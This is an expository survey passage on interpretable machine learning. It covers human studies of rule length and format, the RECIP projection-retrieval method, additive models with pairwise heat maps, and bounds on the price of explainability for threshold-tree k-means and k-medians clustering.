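The strongest evidence against short rules concerns whether people accept them. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, 258 people from an online work platform made 1,002 judgments about 158 pairs of rules that a program had learned from data. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule, usually about equally general. In one pair, both rules predicted that a mushroom was edible. The shorter rule used only the mushroom's smell, while the longer one required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. Participants said which rule was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it, without having to check whether either was true.

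The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between rule length and preference. A positive number means people favoured longer rules. The right-hand column comes from a second experiment, which also tested whether participants understood "and".

| Subject of the rules | First experiment | With a test of "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 0.05 | not reported |
| Quality of living in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
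| Film ratings | −0.01 | not reported |
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People preferred longer rules about cities and mushrooms, and showed no significant preference between longer and shorter rules about traffic or films.

Participants were tested on "and" because the word is ambiguous in ordinary language. An invitation to "friends and colleagues", for example, includes people who are only one or the other. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that each extra condition makes it cover more cases, when it actually makes the rule narrower. The second experiment therefore included questions in which one rule had conditions that could never hold together. The share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. Misreading "and"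 explains at most part of the preference, but if it is this common, it is also a problem when people need to apply rules correctly.

Another possible cause is the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1983), people read about Linda, who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. 85% of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But the added detail fits the description of Linda, and an added condition might make a rule more convincing in the same way.

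Another good reason to prefer longer rules is that they can describe something better. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to pick out an elephant at the zoo, but it leaves out that elephants are large, heavy and grey, with tusks and big ears. A company that wants a profile of its customers may want a longer description, even if one condition is enough to tell two groups apart.

Prior knowledge seems to matter as well. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare models for two datasets. The students found larger models more understandable for labour data, which the researchers expected them to know about, but preferred smaller ones for contact lens data. Kononenko (1993) found that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that listed the weight of every feature for or against a diagnosis. These are judgments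 about explanations, so they don't show that the students or experts would have made fewer mistakes with the longer ones.

People can even find weaker evidence more convincing. In a third experiment, participants saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. They preferred rules with a higher success rate but ignored the number of films. One rule predicted that English-language films get bad ratings, which was true of 52% of 995 films. Another added the condition that the film came out in 2010, and was right for 53% of 55 films. The higher percentage is almost meaningless with so few films. Longer rules tend to cover fewer cases with a higher success rate, so people who see these numbers may choose the longer rule even when the shorter one is more reliable.

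### Why the better format depends on the task

The length of an explanation may matter less than its form. Earlier comparisons of rules with weighted sums had given conflicting results, and Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) investigated why in *Rules or Weights?*. They trained neural networks to classify wine as high or low quality and mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using six features each. They then explained each network with a surrogate, either a threshold tree with two or three levels or a linear formula with three or six non-zero weights. Each surrogate agreed with the network on 90% of the test cases, so even someone who followed it perfectly would predict the network correctly only 90% of the time.

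The researchers analysed data from 340 people, after excluding another 300 who failed a comprehension check. Participants saw a tree, a formula or a mixture of the two, and had to answer some questions without the explanation. Explanation size had no significant effect, although the range of sizes was small. Format mattered more, but its effect differed between the two datasets.

For mushrooms, people predicted the network's output correctly 78.7% of the time with the tree in front of them and 65.6% with the formula. For wine, when people had to remember the explanation, they were correct 72.3% of the time with the formula and 63.9% with the tree. Taking away the tree lowered accuracy on both datasets, but taking away the formula made no significant difference.

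To explain these results, Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a computer model of a person who remembers an explanation and reasons with it. They based its strategies on interviews with 24 students who thought aloud as they worked. The simulated person recalls a fact more easily if they have used it often and recently. Using a feature's weight requires recalling only one fact, but following a tree from memory requires recalling the feature and threshold at each step, and which branch to take next. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72, the same kind of mix-up that Oberauer found with word lists.

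CoXAM also has to choose a strategy $s$. It weighs the chance of a correct answer against the time required:

$$V(s)=P(\text{correct}\mid s)-\gamma\,T(s)$$

Here $T(s)$ is the expected time in seconds, and $\gamma$ is how much accuracy a person will give up to save a second. For wine, the model estimated that following the tree took 9.1 seconds and judging by the weights took 11.1, so someone with a $\gamma$ of 0.01 would choose the tree unless the weights were over two percentage points more accurate. CoXAM uses this trade-off to explain its preference for the tree when both formats were available, even though judging by the weights was slightly more accurate for wine.

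Students used weights in two ways. Some multiplied and added the numbers approximately, while others formed a rough impression from whether each feature was high or low and which way it pushed the prediction. The wine features had larger values, which made mental arithmetic difficult. In CoXAM's simulations, arithmetic gave the right answer for wine 48.1% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the rough impression. For mushrooms, where the numbers were smaller, arithmetic did better, at 62.7% compared with 52.8%. A rough impression also requires little exact recall, which helps explain why people did almost as well without the formula. The tree probably did well for mushrooms because the relationships between the features and the prediction were less linear, though the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller.

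Which format worked better changed again when people had to change the network's prediction by altering one feature. For wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time after learning the formula and 26.8% after learning the tree. For mushrooms, the two formats did not differ significantly. CoXAM suggests that people who had learned the tree repeated an earlier change on about 43% of trials, which was quick but seldom worked.

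Imperfect fidelity made the task harder too. A person can change a feature enough to cross a threshold in the tree without crossing the network's boundary. In CoXAM's simulations, changes that went further past the explanation's boundary succeeded more often. The 90% agreement applied to the original cases and did not guarantee that the tree or formula would still agree with the network after someone changed a feature.

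CoXAM matched the participants' accuracy closely for forward simulation (a correlation of 0.91) and less closely for changing the prediction (0.72). But the researchers had fitted it to each participant, so the match does not show how well it would predict new people's accuracy with a new explanation. The result is better evidence for why a format helped in this study than for which format to use elsewhere.

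### What holds across the studies

Shorter explanations tend to be quicker to use, but new concepts slow people down more than extra lines do. The evidence is more mixed on whether shorter explanations help people predict a model's output (forward simulation). People predicted better when they saw a two-feature model in full, and Huysmans and colleagues also found that people answered more accurately with smaller models. But accuracy did not change measurably between 2 and 10 lines of rules about aliens, or between smaller and larger explanations of wine and mushrooms. Differences in size may matter only when they are large or when people are under pressure.

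Lage et al. and Rawshan et al. both found that people who could predict an output had much more trouble answering questions about changes to the input. A good score on predicting outputs (forward simulation) is therefore weak evidence that a rejected applicant would know what to change.

In the apartment experiments, reducing the model from eight features to two did not make people better at catching its errors or more willing to follow its accurate predictions. People also did not consistently find short rules more believable than long ones, and those who knew the subject sometimes preferred longer rules.

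## Classifying each case with two or three original features

A model with only two features is easy to follow, but it will predict badly if different cases depend on different features. A lender might need income and debt to judge one applicant, and account age and missed payments to judge another. Two methods draw on many features while showing people only one or two at a time. Projection retrieval chooses a small set of features for each case and predicts from those alone. An additive model with pairwise terms sums the contributions of many single features and pairs for every case.

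### One view for each case

Fiterau and Dubrawski (2012), in *Projection Retrieval for Classification*, give the example of a border checkpoint where sensors take many measurements of each vehicle to detect radioactive material. A classifier uses these measurements to decide whether the vehicle may carry a nuclear threat. A border agent checks the decision and chooses whether to send the vehicle for a costly inspection. Fiterau and Dubrawski expect the agent to understand the decision, and so check it, more easily if the classifier uses a few of the original measurements without combining them into new features. The agent can then look at a plot of two measurements and see whether the vehicle lies among earlier threats or among harmless vehicles. Fiterau and Dubrawski did not test this expectation on border agents.

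Their model has three parts: a set of axis-aligned projections, a classifier $h_j$ for each projection $\pi_j$, and a selector $g$ that picks one projection for each case. No projection may have more than $d$ features, and they suggest a $d$ of 2 or 3 if people will look at the plots. The aim is to minimise the chance of a wrong prediction:

$$\Pr\left[\,y\neq h_{g(x)}\big(\pi_{g(x)}(x)\big)\right]$$

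Here $\pi_{g(x)}(x)$ is the case $x$ reduced to the features in its selected view. No single view has to work for every vehicle. One pair of measurements might separate threats from harmless vehicles among trucks, and a different pair among cars.

The selected view makes the prediction, so its fidelity is guaranteed to be perfect, unlike a surrogate's. But the plot does not show why the selector chose that view. To predict the system's output for a new vehicle, the agent would need the selector and all the views.

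### How the RECIP algorithm finds the views

A dataset with seven features has 28 views that use one or two of them, and a dataset with 100 features has 5,050. Fiterau and Dubrawski's algorithm, RECIP, scores every training case in every view and then looks for a small set of views that works well for all the cases.

The score compares two distances. In view $j$, let $s_{ij}$ be the distance from case $i$ to its $k$th nearest neighbour of the same class, and $o_{ij}$ the distance to its $k$th nearest neighbour of the other class. The score is

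$$Z_{ij}=\left(\frac{s_{ij}}{o_{ij}}\right)^{d_j(1-\alpha)}$$

where $d_j$ is the number of features in the view and $\alpha$ is a constant close to 1 (it has to be slightly below 1 for a low score to be good). A low score means that the case is close to its own class and far from the other.

RECIP uses distances to estimate densities. If the $k$th nearest threat is close, threats are common in that part of the plot. The exponent includes the number of features because the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius, and the volume of a sphere with the cube. The scores estimate conditional entropy, the uncertainty about a case's class that remains once its features in the view are known. This entropy limits how low the error of any classifier in that view can be, so RECIP can score a view before a particular classifier is chosen.

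The scores form a matrix with a row for each case and a column for each view. The made-up matrix below has five cases and three views, and leaves out the exponent.

| Case | View A | View B | View C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If every case uses its best view, the scores add up to 1.1, and the model needs all three views. Without view C, only case 2 has to switch to another view, and the total rises to 1.2. With a single view, the total is at least 2.7. Two views are therefore a good compromise here. A large matrix has too many combinations of views to check them all, and Fiterau and Dubrawski state that no method can solve the problem exactly in a reasonable time.

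RECIP turns the problem into a regression with a penalty, a version of the trade-off between loss and size described earlier. Let $T_i$ be the lowest score in row $i$, and let $B_{ij}$ be the share of case $i$ that RECIP assigns to view $j$. The shares in each row add up to 1. RECIP minimises

$$\sum_i\Big(T_i-\sum_j Z_{ij}B_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j\delta_j\sum_i B_{ij}$$

The first part is small when every case uses a view almost as good as its best one. The second part adds a penalty $\delta_j$ for using view $j$. A uniform penalty would have no effect, because the shares always add up to the number of cases, so RECIP adjusts the penalties. It starts with a penalty of 1 for every view, solves the regression, and resets each penalty to 1 minus the fraction of all the shares that the view received, so views with larger shares get smaller penalties. RECIP repeats this until the penalties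 settle, and keeps the views that still have a share of any case.

In the example, the first round assigns two cases to A, two to B and one to C, so the penalties become 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. Case 2 would score 0.1 worse in view A than in C, but A's penalty is 0.2 lower. If $\lambda$ is above 0.1, the case moves to A completely and view C disappears.

### Selecting a view for a new vehicle

A new vehicle's class is unknown, so RECIP computes the distance ratio twice for each view it has kept, once as if the vehicle were a threat and once as if it were harmless. It then picks the combination of view and class with the lowest score. The table gives made-up distances for one vehicle and three views. All three views have two features, so the exponent is the same and the ratios are directly comparable.

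| View | Distance to threats | Distance to harmless vehicles | Ratio if a threat | Ratio if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma rays and weight | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| Neutrons and cargo density | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| Gamma rays and length | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.67 |

The lowest ratio is 0.25, so RECIP classifies the vehicle as a threat and shows the agent the plot of neutrons against cargo density. A majority vote among the views would have classified it as harmless, by two to one. Fiterau and Dubrawski compared selection with voting on artificial data in which each case's class depended on one pair of features. With two such pairs, selection classified 93.3% of cases correctly and voting 73.6%.

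Showing only one plot can make it harder for the agent to catch mistakes. The vehicle looks harmless in the other two plots, but the agent never sees them. RECIP always shows the plot in which the case looks most clear-cut, so even a wrong prediction will tend to come with a convincing picture. If RECIP also showed the best plot for the opposite class (here, gamma rays against length), the agent could compare the two.

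### When the right views are known

To check whether RECIP finds the right views, Fiterau and Dubrawski generated datasets with seven features and between one and seven planted patterns. Each pattern was a batch of cases whose class depended on one pair of features, and a high value of one of those features marked the cases in the batch. The study compared RECIP with the nearest-neighbours method, which used all seven features to find the most similar earlier cases and predicted the most common class among them. The table shows accuracy without added noise, and its last column shows recall, the share of the true views that RECIP found.

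| Planted patterns | RECIP | RECIP, given the true views | Nearest neighbours, all features | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 79.1% | 100% |
| 3 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 79.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 87.1% | 80.4% | 77% |
| 7 | 75.3% | 84.3% | 80.5% | 63% |

With one pattern, five of the seven features are irrelevant. They distort the distances that nearest neighbours uses, while RECIP ignores them and is 18 points more accurate. With seven patterns, RECIP is 5 points less accurate than nearest neighbours.

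RECIP falls behind because it finds too few views, not because it is limited to two features. Given all seven true views, it beat nearest neighbours by about 4 points, even with the two-feature limit. It lost 9 points because it found only four or five of the seven on average. Accuracy also fell from 97.5% to 84.3% when the true views were given, probably because the patterns overlap and the selector has more chances to pick the wrong one. RECIP hardly ever kept a false view, even with noisy data.

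Fiterau and Dubrawski built these data so that a pair of features would decide every case, which suits the method. The results show that RECIP can find such a structure when there are few patterns, but not how often real data have one.

### Real data without a limit on features

Fiterau and Dubrawski also ran RECIP on six real datasets.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbours | RECIP |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 84.2% | 82.8% |
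| Breast tissue | 100% | 100% |
| Cell (treated and untreated cells) | 70.7% | 76.4% |
| MiniBOONE (particle physics) | 79.0% | 74.0% |
| Spam | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Vowel (speech sounds) | 98.4% | 98.4% |

For the real data, Fiterau and Dubrawski allowed views of any size, up to all the features at once. The differences in this table, such as the gain of 6 points on Cell and the loss of 5 on MiniBOONE, therefore don't measure the effect on accuracy of limiting each case to two features. It is also unclear how thorough the search was. The Spam data have 57 features, which can form more than $10^{17}$ different views, so RECIP cannot have scored them all.

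On the Vowel data, RECIP matched nearest neighbours by choosing a single view that contained every feature, too many to plot. Whenever Fiterau and Dubrawski allowed fewer features per view, RECIP chose views of only one feature. They do not report the accuracy of those views, but they take the strong result for nearest neighbours as a sign that all the features matter jointly. Limiting views to two or three features probably lowers accuracy a lot on data like these.

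For Spam, the two most informative views had two features each. One plots the total length of text in capital letters against the longest run of capitals, and the other plots the same total against the frequency of the word "your". Both views use intuitive signs of spam. Fiterau and Dubrawski report that RECIP classified the emails assigned to these views almost flawlessly. Since its overall accuracy was only 76.8%, it must have done much worse on the other emails. A demonstration that uses the best views can therefore make the whole model look better than it is.

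*Informative Projection Recovery for Classification, Clustering and Regression* (Fiterau and Dubrawski, 2013) replaced the method's entropy scores with estimates of the loss at each point, so that the method could group cases and predict numbers as well as classes.

In *Semi automated adjudication of vital sign alerts in step-down units*, the same group (Fiterau, Dubrawski and colleagues, 2015) later asked two clinicians to judge 40 hospital alerts about patients' breathing rate or blood oxygen. Some alerts were real and others came from faulty readings. The clinicians first judged them using only low-dimensional plots, which the system chose and whose features were statistics computed from the vital signs. They then judged the same alerts from the full charts.

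The plots were enough for a correct judgment on 23 alerts. The clinicians needed the chart for 5, and the chart contradicted the plot for 2. They disagreed with each other about the remaining 10, including 7 of the 20 oxygen alerts. The researchers estimate that the system roughly halved the work of reviewing alerts. That is encouraging for the border agent, but the study was small and did not compare these plots with larger or differently chosen ones, so it cannot show that the small number of features helped.

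### What one-feature views miss

The limit matters most when features affect the outcome only in combination. For example, a stairway light with one switch at the top and another at the bottom is usually wired to be on when exactly one switch is up, a relationship called exclusive-or.

| Top switch | Bottom switch | Light |
|---|---|---|
| down | down | off |
| down | up | on |
| up | down | on |
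| up | up | off |

If all four combinations of switch positions are equally common, the light is on half the time whichever position one switch is in. Either switch alone therefore predicts the light no better than chance, while both together predict it perfectly. The Type II categories in Shepard's experiments have the same structure.

Adding two one-feature views together does not solve the problem. Suppose that the top switch contributes a score $f$, the bottom switch contributes a score $g$, and we predict "on" when the sum is above a cut-off $c$. The two rows in which the light is on require

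$$f(\text{up})+g(\text{down})>c \quad\text{and}\quad f(\text{down})+g(\text{up})>c,$$

so the four scores together must exceed $2c$. The other two rows require $f(\text{up})+g(\text{up})\le c$ and $f(\text{down})+g(\text{down})\le c$, so the same four scores can be at most $2c$. No choice of scores satisfies both requirements, and the best sum gets three of the four rows right.

A method that tests features one at a time and discards the useless ones would discard both switches. RECIP scores pairs directly, so it can find them. But a limit of two features causes the same problem when the outcome depends on three. If a third switch is added, the light is on when an odd number of switches are up. Knowing the positions of any two switches then leaves the chance that the light is on at one half, so every two-feature view is useless.

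Features in real data probably rarely cancel out so exactly, but a weaker form of the problem affects many explanations. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with the term $3X_1X_2$, where $X_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The prediction rises by 3 for each unit of $X_1$ when $X_2$ is 1, and falls by 3 when $X_2$ is −1. On average $X_1$ seems to have no effect, and methods that handle interactions differently will assign it different importance.

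GRANITE deals with this by dividing the data into regions where such interactions are as weak as possible. In the example, it splits the cases by the value of $X_2$ and describes the effect of $X_1$ simply and separately in each half. As in projection retrieval, the explanation depends on where a case falls. But GRANITE describes an existing model, so its simplicity can reduce fidelity but not accuracy. The reader still needs both features to understand the effect of $X_1$, because $X_2$ determines which region a case belongs to.

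### Adding up many small views

A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values of the curves. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added terms for pairs of features, each of which can be drawn as a heat map:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

The curves $f_i$ and maps $f_{ij}$ can have almost any shape. The link function $g$ puts the prediction on a scale where it makes sense to add their values, which for yes/no outcomes is the logarithm of the odds. A pair of features needs a map only if its joint effect can't be written as the sum of two curves. In the function $\log(x_1^2x_3)+x_2x_3$, for example, $x_2$ and $x_3$ need a map, but $x_1$ and $x_3$ don't, because the logarithm splits into $2\log x_1+\log x_3$.

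Lou and colleagues first fit a curve for each feature, then look for pairs of features that explain the remaining error. By then, no threshold on a single feature can reduce the error further, so an ordinary decision tree would have to choose its first split at random. Their method, FAST, cuts both features at once. It predicts the average remaining error in each of the four resulting quadrants and ranks every pair by how much its best two cuts reduce the error. In an exclusive-or, the cuts separate the four combinations, so the pair ranks high.

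FAST is quick but needs a lot of data. In tests with 100 features, it took about a million cases to rank pairs reasonably well. When features are strongly correlated, it can also select a pair in which one of the two features that actually interact has been replaced by a feature correlated with it. In one test, the weight on such a pair fell quickly as the model was fitted, but a heat map of two features is still only weak evidence that they interact.

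The table shows error rates on five classification datasets. The complex model used for comparison is a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

| Dataset | Heat maps | Error with curves only | Error with curves and maps | Random forest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 120 | 17.84% | 8.62% | 6.16% |
| Magic | 45 | 14.85% | 13.88% | 12.45% |
| Spambase | 1,000 | 5.09% | 4.78% | 4.76% |
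| Gisette | 1,000 | 3.95% | 2.91% | 3.25% |
| Physics | 1,000 | 28.83% | 28.20% | 28.48% |

Heat maps halved the error on Letter, so interactions between features matter there. On Spambase, the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. Averaged over the five datasets, the maps removed 19% of the error that the curves left, and random forests removed 21%. Pairs of features are therefore often enough, provided the model can use many of them.

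Spambase appears to be the same collection of emails on which RECIP reached 76.8% accuracy, or about 23% error. The two papers may have divided the emails differently, but the gap between their results is very large. Nearest neighbours on all the features did no better than RECIP, so the gap probably comes more from measuring similarity by distance than from using only a few features for each email.

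### Simple pictures, long models

A person can look at every term in these models, which is why Lou and colleagues consider them intelligible. But the Letter model has 16 curves and 120 maps, the Spambase model has over a thousand plots, and no single plot determines a prediction. In RECIP, one plot does determine the prediction, though the choice of plot is hidden.

Whether the length is a problem depends on the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that uses 46 curves and 10 maps to predict which pneumonia patients will die. Accuracy here is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above one who survived. It was 0.858 with the maps, 0.854 without them, and 0.846 for a random forest, so the model with 56 pictures was no less accurate than the forest. One map shows that risk rises with age among patients without cancer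 but is highest for the youngest among those with cancer, a pattern that separate curves for age and cancer could not have shown.

The most useful picture, a simple one, showed that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying, because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home. Anyone who looks at the asthma term can see the problem and set the term to zero. In the 1990s, researchers working on the same prediction task had rejected more accurate neural networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned.

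Caruana and colleagues also used 3,956 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their model has 4,456 terms. For each of three patients, they showed the six terms that raised the predicted risk most, instead of trying to examine every term. They acknowledged that six terms do not fully explain the prediction.

One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, while the average was 8.9%. On the log-odds scale, the difference is about 4.95, and the six terms in the short explanation contribute 1.49 of it. Adding only those terms to the average would put the patient's risk at about 30%. The terms are accurate, but they leave most of the difference unexplained.

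Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that even the individual heat maps are often hard to read. Those produced by standard software can have irregular contours and sharp local changes, which make them hard to check against expert knowledge. Koike's model uses a fixed number of maps, usually 15, and limits each to one smooth hill or valley, which may be tilted or lopsided. Training selects the two features for each map.

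A person can follow a whole prediction from Koike's model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic, because the entire model is three maps and a constant. The six hospital terms, by contrast, are only part of their model. One Titanic passenger gets 0.005 from the map of sex and class, −2.012 from age and class, and 0.097 from sex and the number of siblings or spouses aboard. Adding the constant of −0.010 gives a total of about −1.92, or a 13% chance of survival. Nearly all of the total comes from the passenger being an adult in a lower class.

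How much accuracy Koike's model loses depends on the data. For bicycle rentals, the typical error was 99.8 with curves only, 66.0 with Koike's 15 maps, and 49.4 with the standard software's curves and unrestricted maps. Koike's model therefore achieved about two-thirds of the standard software's improvement over curves alone. By default, the standard software can use 13 curves and 65 maps for these data, about five times as many pictures as Koike's model. On the other five datasets, Koike's model was about as accurate as models with curves only. Adding maps generally improved accuracy, so users can choose how many they are willing to inspect. Koike did not test whether people read the smoother maps more accurately.

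## Single-feature thresholds and what they cost in clustering

Unlike the plots and heat maps above, single-feature thresholds rule out slanted boundaries. The resulting loss is easy to calculate for a straight slanted line. Researchers have also studied this loss closely in clustering, which groups cases without known outcomes to learn from.

### Approximating a slanted line with steps

In the earlier example, cases are spread evenly over a square where the features $x$ and $y$ run from 0 to 1, and a case is positive when $x+y$ exceeds 1. A single threshold misclassifies at least a quarter of the square, and a staircase with $m$ equal steps misclassifies $1/(4m)$ of it. The staircase's error is the total area of the $2m$ small triangles between it and the true diagonal boundary. Each triangle has two short sides of length $1/(2m)$, so its area is $1/(8m^2)$.

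Five steps therefore leave an error of 5%. The staircase has five horizontal and four vertical edges, each needing its own threshold, so the tree has nine thresholds and ten leaves.

No other threshold tree with ten leaves does better. Each leaf makes one prediction for a whole rectangle. If the true line crosses a rectangle over a horizontal distance $w$, the rectangle contains a triangle of area $w^2/2$ on each side of the line, so either prediction is wrong on at least that area. The distances for all $L$ leaves add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. The total error is therefore at least $1/(2L)$, and halving it takes twice as many leaves.

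The true rule fits in one line, so requiring short explanations can conflict with requiring single-feature thresholds. The ten-leaf tree seems simpler if we count only the tests used for each decision. Three tests are enough to find which of the five strips a case is in, and a fourth compares $y$ with that strip's threshold. But someone who reads only those four tests will not learn that the rule depends on a sum.

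### The price of explainability

A supermarket might want to sort its customers into $k$ groups without knowing in advance what the groups are. Standard methods give each group a centre and try to keep customers close to their centres. If $c(x)$ is the centre of the group that contains customer $x$, and $i$ runs over the features, the two usual costs are

$$\text{cost}_{k\text{-medians}}=\sum_x\sum_i|x_i-c_i(x)| \qquad\qquad \text{cost}_{k\text{-means}}=\sum_x\sum_i\big(x_i-c_i(x)\big)^2.$$

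The best centre for a given group is the median of each feature under the first cost and the mean under the second.

A customer belongs to the nearest centre, and which centre is nearest usually depends on all the features. Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, proposed describing the clusters with a threshold tree that has $k$ leaves, one for each cluster. Such a tree has $k-1$ thresholds, so it uses at most $k-1$ features even if the data have thousands. The price of explainability is the cost of the best clustering such a tree can express, divided by the cost of the best unrestricted clustering. A price of 1 means that the two costs are equal.

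For example, suppose six customers rate three products from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like).

| Customer | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| E | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| F | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The best two clusters under k-medians are A, B and C, with a centre of 1 on every product, and D, E and F, with a centre of −1. Every customer is 1 away from their centre, so the cost is 6. No single threshold can produce these clusters, because each product has one neutral customer from each group. Splitting on whether product 1 is rated above 0.5 puts A with D, E and F. A is then 5 from the centre instead of 1, which raises the cost to 10 and makes the price 5/3. The same pattern with $d$ products gives a price of at least $2-1/d$.

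Dasgupta and colleagues proved that, for two clusters, the best single threshold gives at most twice the optimal k-medians cost. Let $t$ be the fewest customers that any threshold misplaces, and let $D$ be the distance between the two centres. Moving a customer to the other cluster adds at most $D$ to the cost, so the best threshold adds at most $tD$. Because every threshold misplaces at least $t$ customers, the clusters overlap enough on each feature to form $t$ pairs, with one customer from each cluster, whose values are tied or in the wrong order. On that feature, the distances of each pair from their own centres add up to at least the gap between the centres. Summing over all pairs and features shows that the original clustering already cost at least $tD$, so the threshold at most doubles the cost. Under k-means, the worst-case ratio for two clusters is between 3 and 4.

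### When one mistake is expensive

Dasgupta and colleagues show that a natural way to build a tree for more clusters can fail badly. The method is to run a standard clustering method and then train an ordinary decision tree to predict each case's cluster. In their example, 500 cases lie close to (−2, 0), 500 lie close to (2, 0), and two outliers lie far above them at (−2, $v$) and (2, $v$). The best three clusters are the two large groups and the pair of outliers.

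ID3, a standard program for learning decision trees, first separates left from right because that sorts almost every case correctly. This split also separates the two outliers, and with only one more split allowed, one of them ends up in a leaf with a large group. The tree agrees with the original clustering on 1,001 of the 1,002 cases, but its clustering cost grows without limit as $v$ increases. A tree that first separates top from bottom matches the original clustering on every case.

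A tree can therefore have almost perfect fidelity to a clustering and still have a very high clustering cost. It can also move many cases to the wrong cluster while barely raising that cost, if those cases lie almost halfway between two centres. The price of explainability measures how much worse the tree's clusters are by the clustering method's own standard, so it doesn't show how faithfully the tree reproduces the original clusters.

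Dasgupta and colleagues' own algorithm, Iterative Mistake Minimization (IMM), starts from an ordinary clustering with known centres, called the reference clustering. At each step it picks the threshold that separates the fewest cases from their centres, as long as at least one centre lies on each side. In their illustration with five clusters, the four thresholds misplace 1, 2, 12 and 0 cases. If the tree is $H$ tests deep, its k-medians cost is at most $2H+1$ times that of the reference clustering. A tree for ten clusters can be nine tests deep, so the guarantee can be as weak as a factor of 19.

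### Choosing thresholds at random

Three groups of researchers independently found that random thresholds give a much better guarantee. The algorithm repeatedly picks a random feature and a random threshold for it. If the threshold separates centres that share a leaf, the algorithm splits that leaf. Otherwise, it discards the threshold. It stops when every leaf contains one centre. Each case then belongs to the centre in its leaf, which may not be the nearest one.

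Suppose a case has a value of 0 on three features, and three centres each differ from it on a different feature. One centre is 1 away and the other two are 10 away. A threshold separates a centre from the case only if it falls between their values on a feature, so the chance of separation is proportional to the centre's distance from the case.

| First two useful thresholds | Probability | Distance to the final centre |
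|---|---|---|
| The first cuts off the near centre | 1/21, or 4.8% | 10 |
| The first cuts off a far centre, the second the near one | 20/231, or 8.7% | 10 |
| Both cut off far centres | 200/231, or 86.6% | 1 |

The expected distance is 2.21, compared with 1 in the reference clustering. Now let the far centres be a distance $M$ away instead of 10. When $j$ of them remain, the next threshold cuts off the near centre with probability $1/(jM+1)$, which adds $M-1$ to the distance. As $M$ grows, the expected addition approaches $1/j$. The total therefore approaches $1+\tfrac12+1=2.5$ for three centres, and for $k$ centres it approaches

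$$1+H_{k-1},\qquad\text{where}\quad H_{k-1}=1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{k-1}.$$

Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* that no arrangement of centres is worse for this algorithm under k-medians. The expected total cost is the sum of each case's expected cost, so proving the bound for one case is enough.

The proof is short when every centre differs from the case on its own feature, as in the example. Let the distances be $d_1\le d_2\le\dots\le d_k$, and suppose that the bound holds for $k-1$ centres. The first threshold cuts off the nearest centre with probability $d_1/(d_1+\dots+d_k)$. The expected distance is then at most the average of the other distances, because farther centres tend to go earlier. If the nearest centre survives, $k-1$ centres remain and the expected distance is at most $(1+H_{k-2})d_1$. The total is at most

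$$\frac{d_1}{d_1+\dots+d_k}\cdot\frac{d_2+\dots+d_k}{k-1}+(1+H_{k-2})\,d_1\;\le\;\Big(\frac1{k-1}+1+H_{k-2}\Big)d_1=(1+H_{k-1})\,d_1.$$

Several research groups had found this argument, but it doesn't hold in every case. One threshold can remove several centres at once, and a far centre can then be more likely to survive than a near one. Most of the difficulty was in extending the proof to such cases.

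Since the average over random trees is within the bound, at least one tree is too. The best tree's k-medians objective is therefore at most 2 times the unrestricted optimum for two clusters, 2.5 times for three, about 3.8 times for ten and about 6.2 times for a hundred.

### How the bounds improved

Makarychev and Shan (2021), in *Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means*, and Esfandiari, Mirrokni and Narayanan (2022) had proved weaker bounds for more complicated versions of the random algorithm. Except for the harmonic formula, the bounds in the table omit constant factors, so they show how the price of explainability grows with $k$ but not its value for a particular $k$.

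| Work | Upper bound for k-medians | Upper bound for k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and colleagues | $k$ | $k^2$ |
| Makarychev and Shan | $\log k\,\log\log k$ | $k\log k\,\log\log k$ |
| Esfandiari and colleagues | $\log k\,\log\log k$ | $k\log k$ |
| Gupta and colleagues | $1+H_{k-1}$ | $k\log\log k$ |

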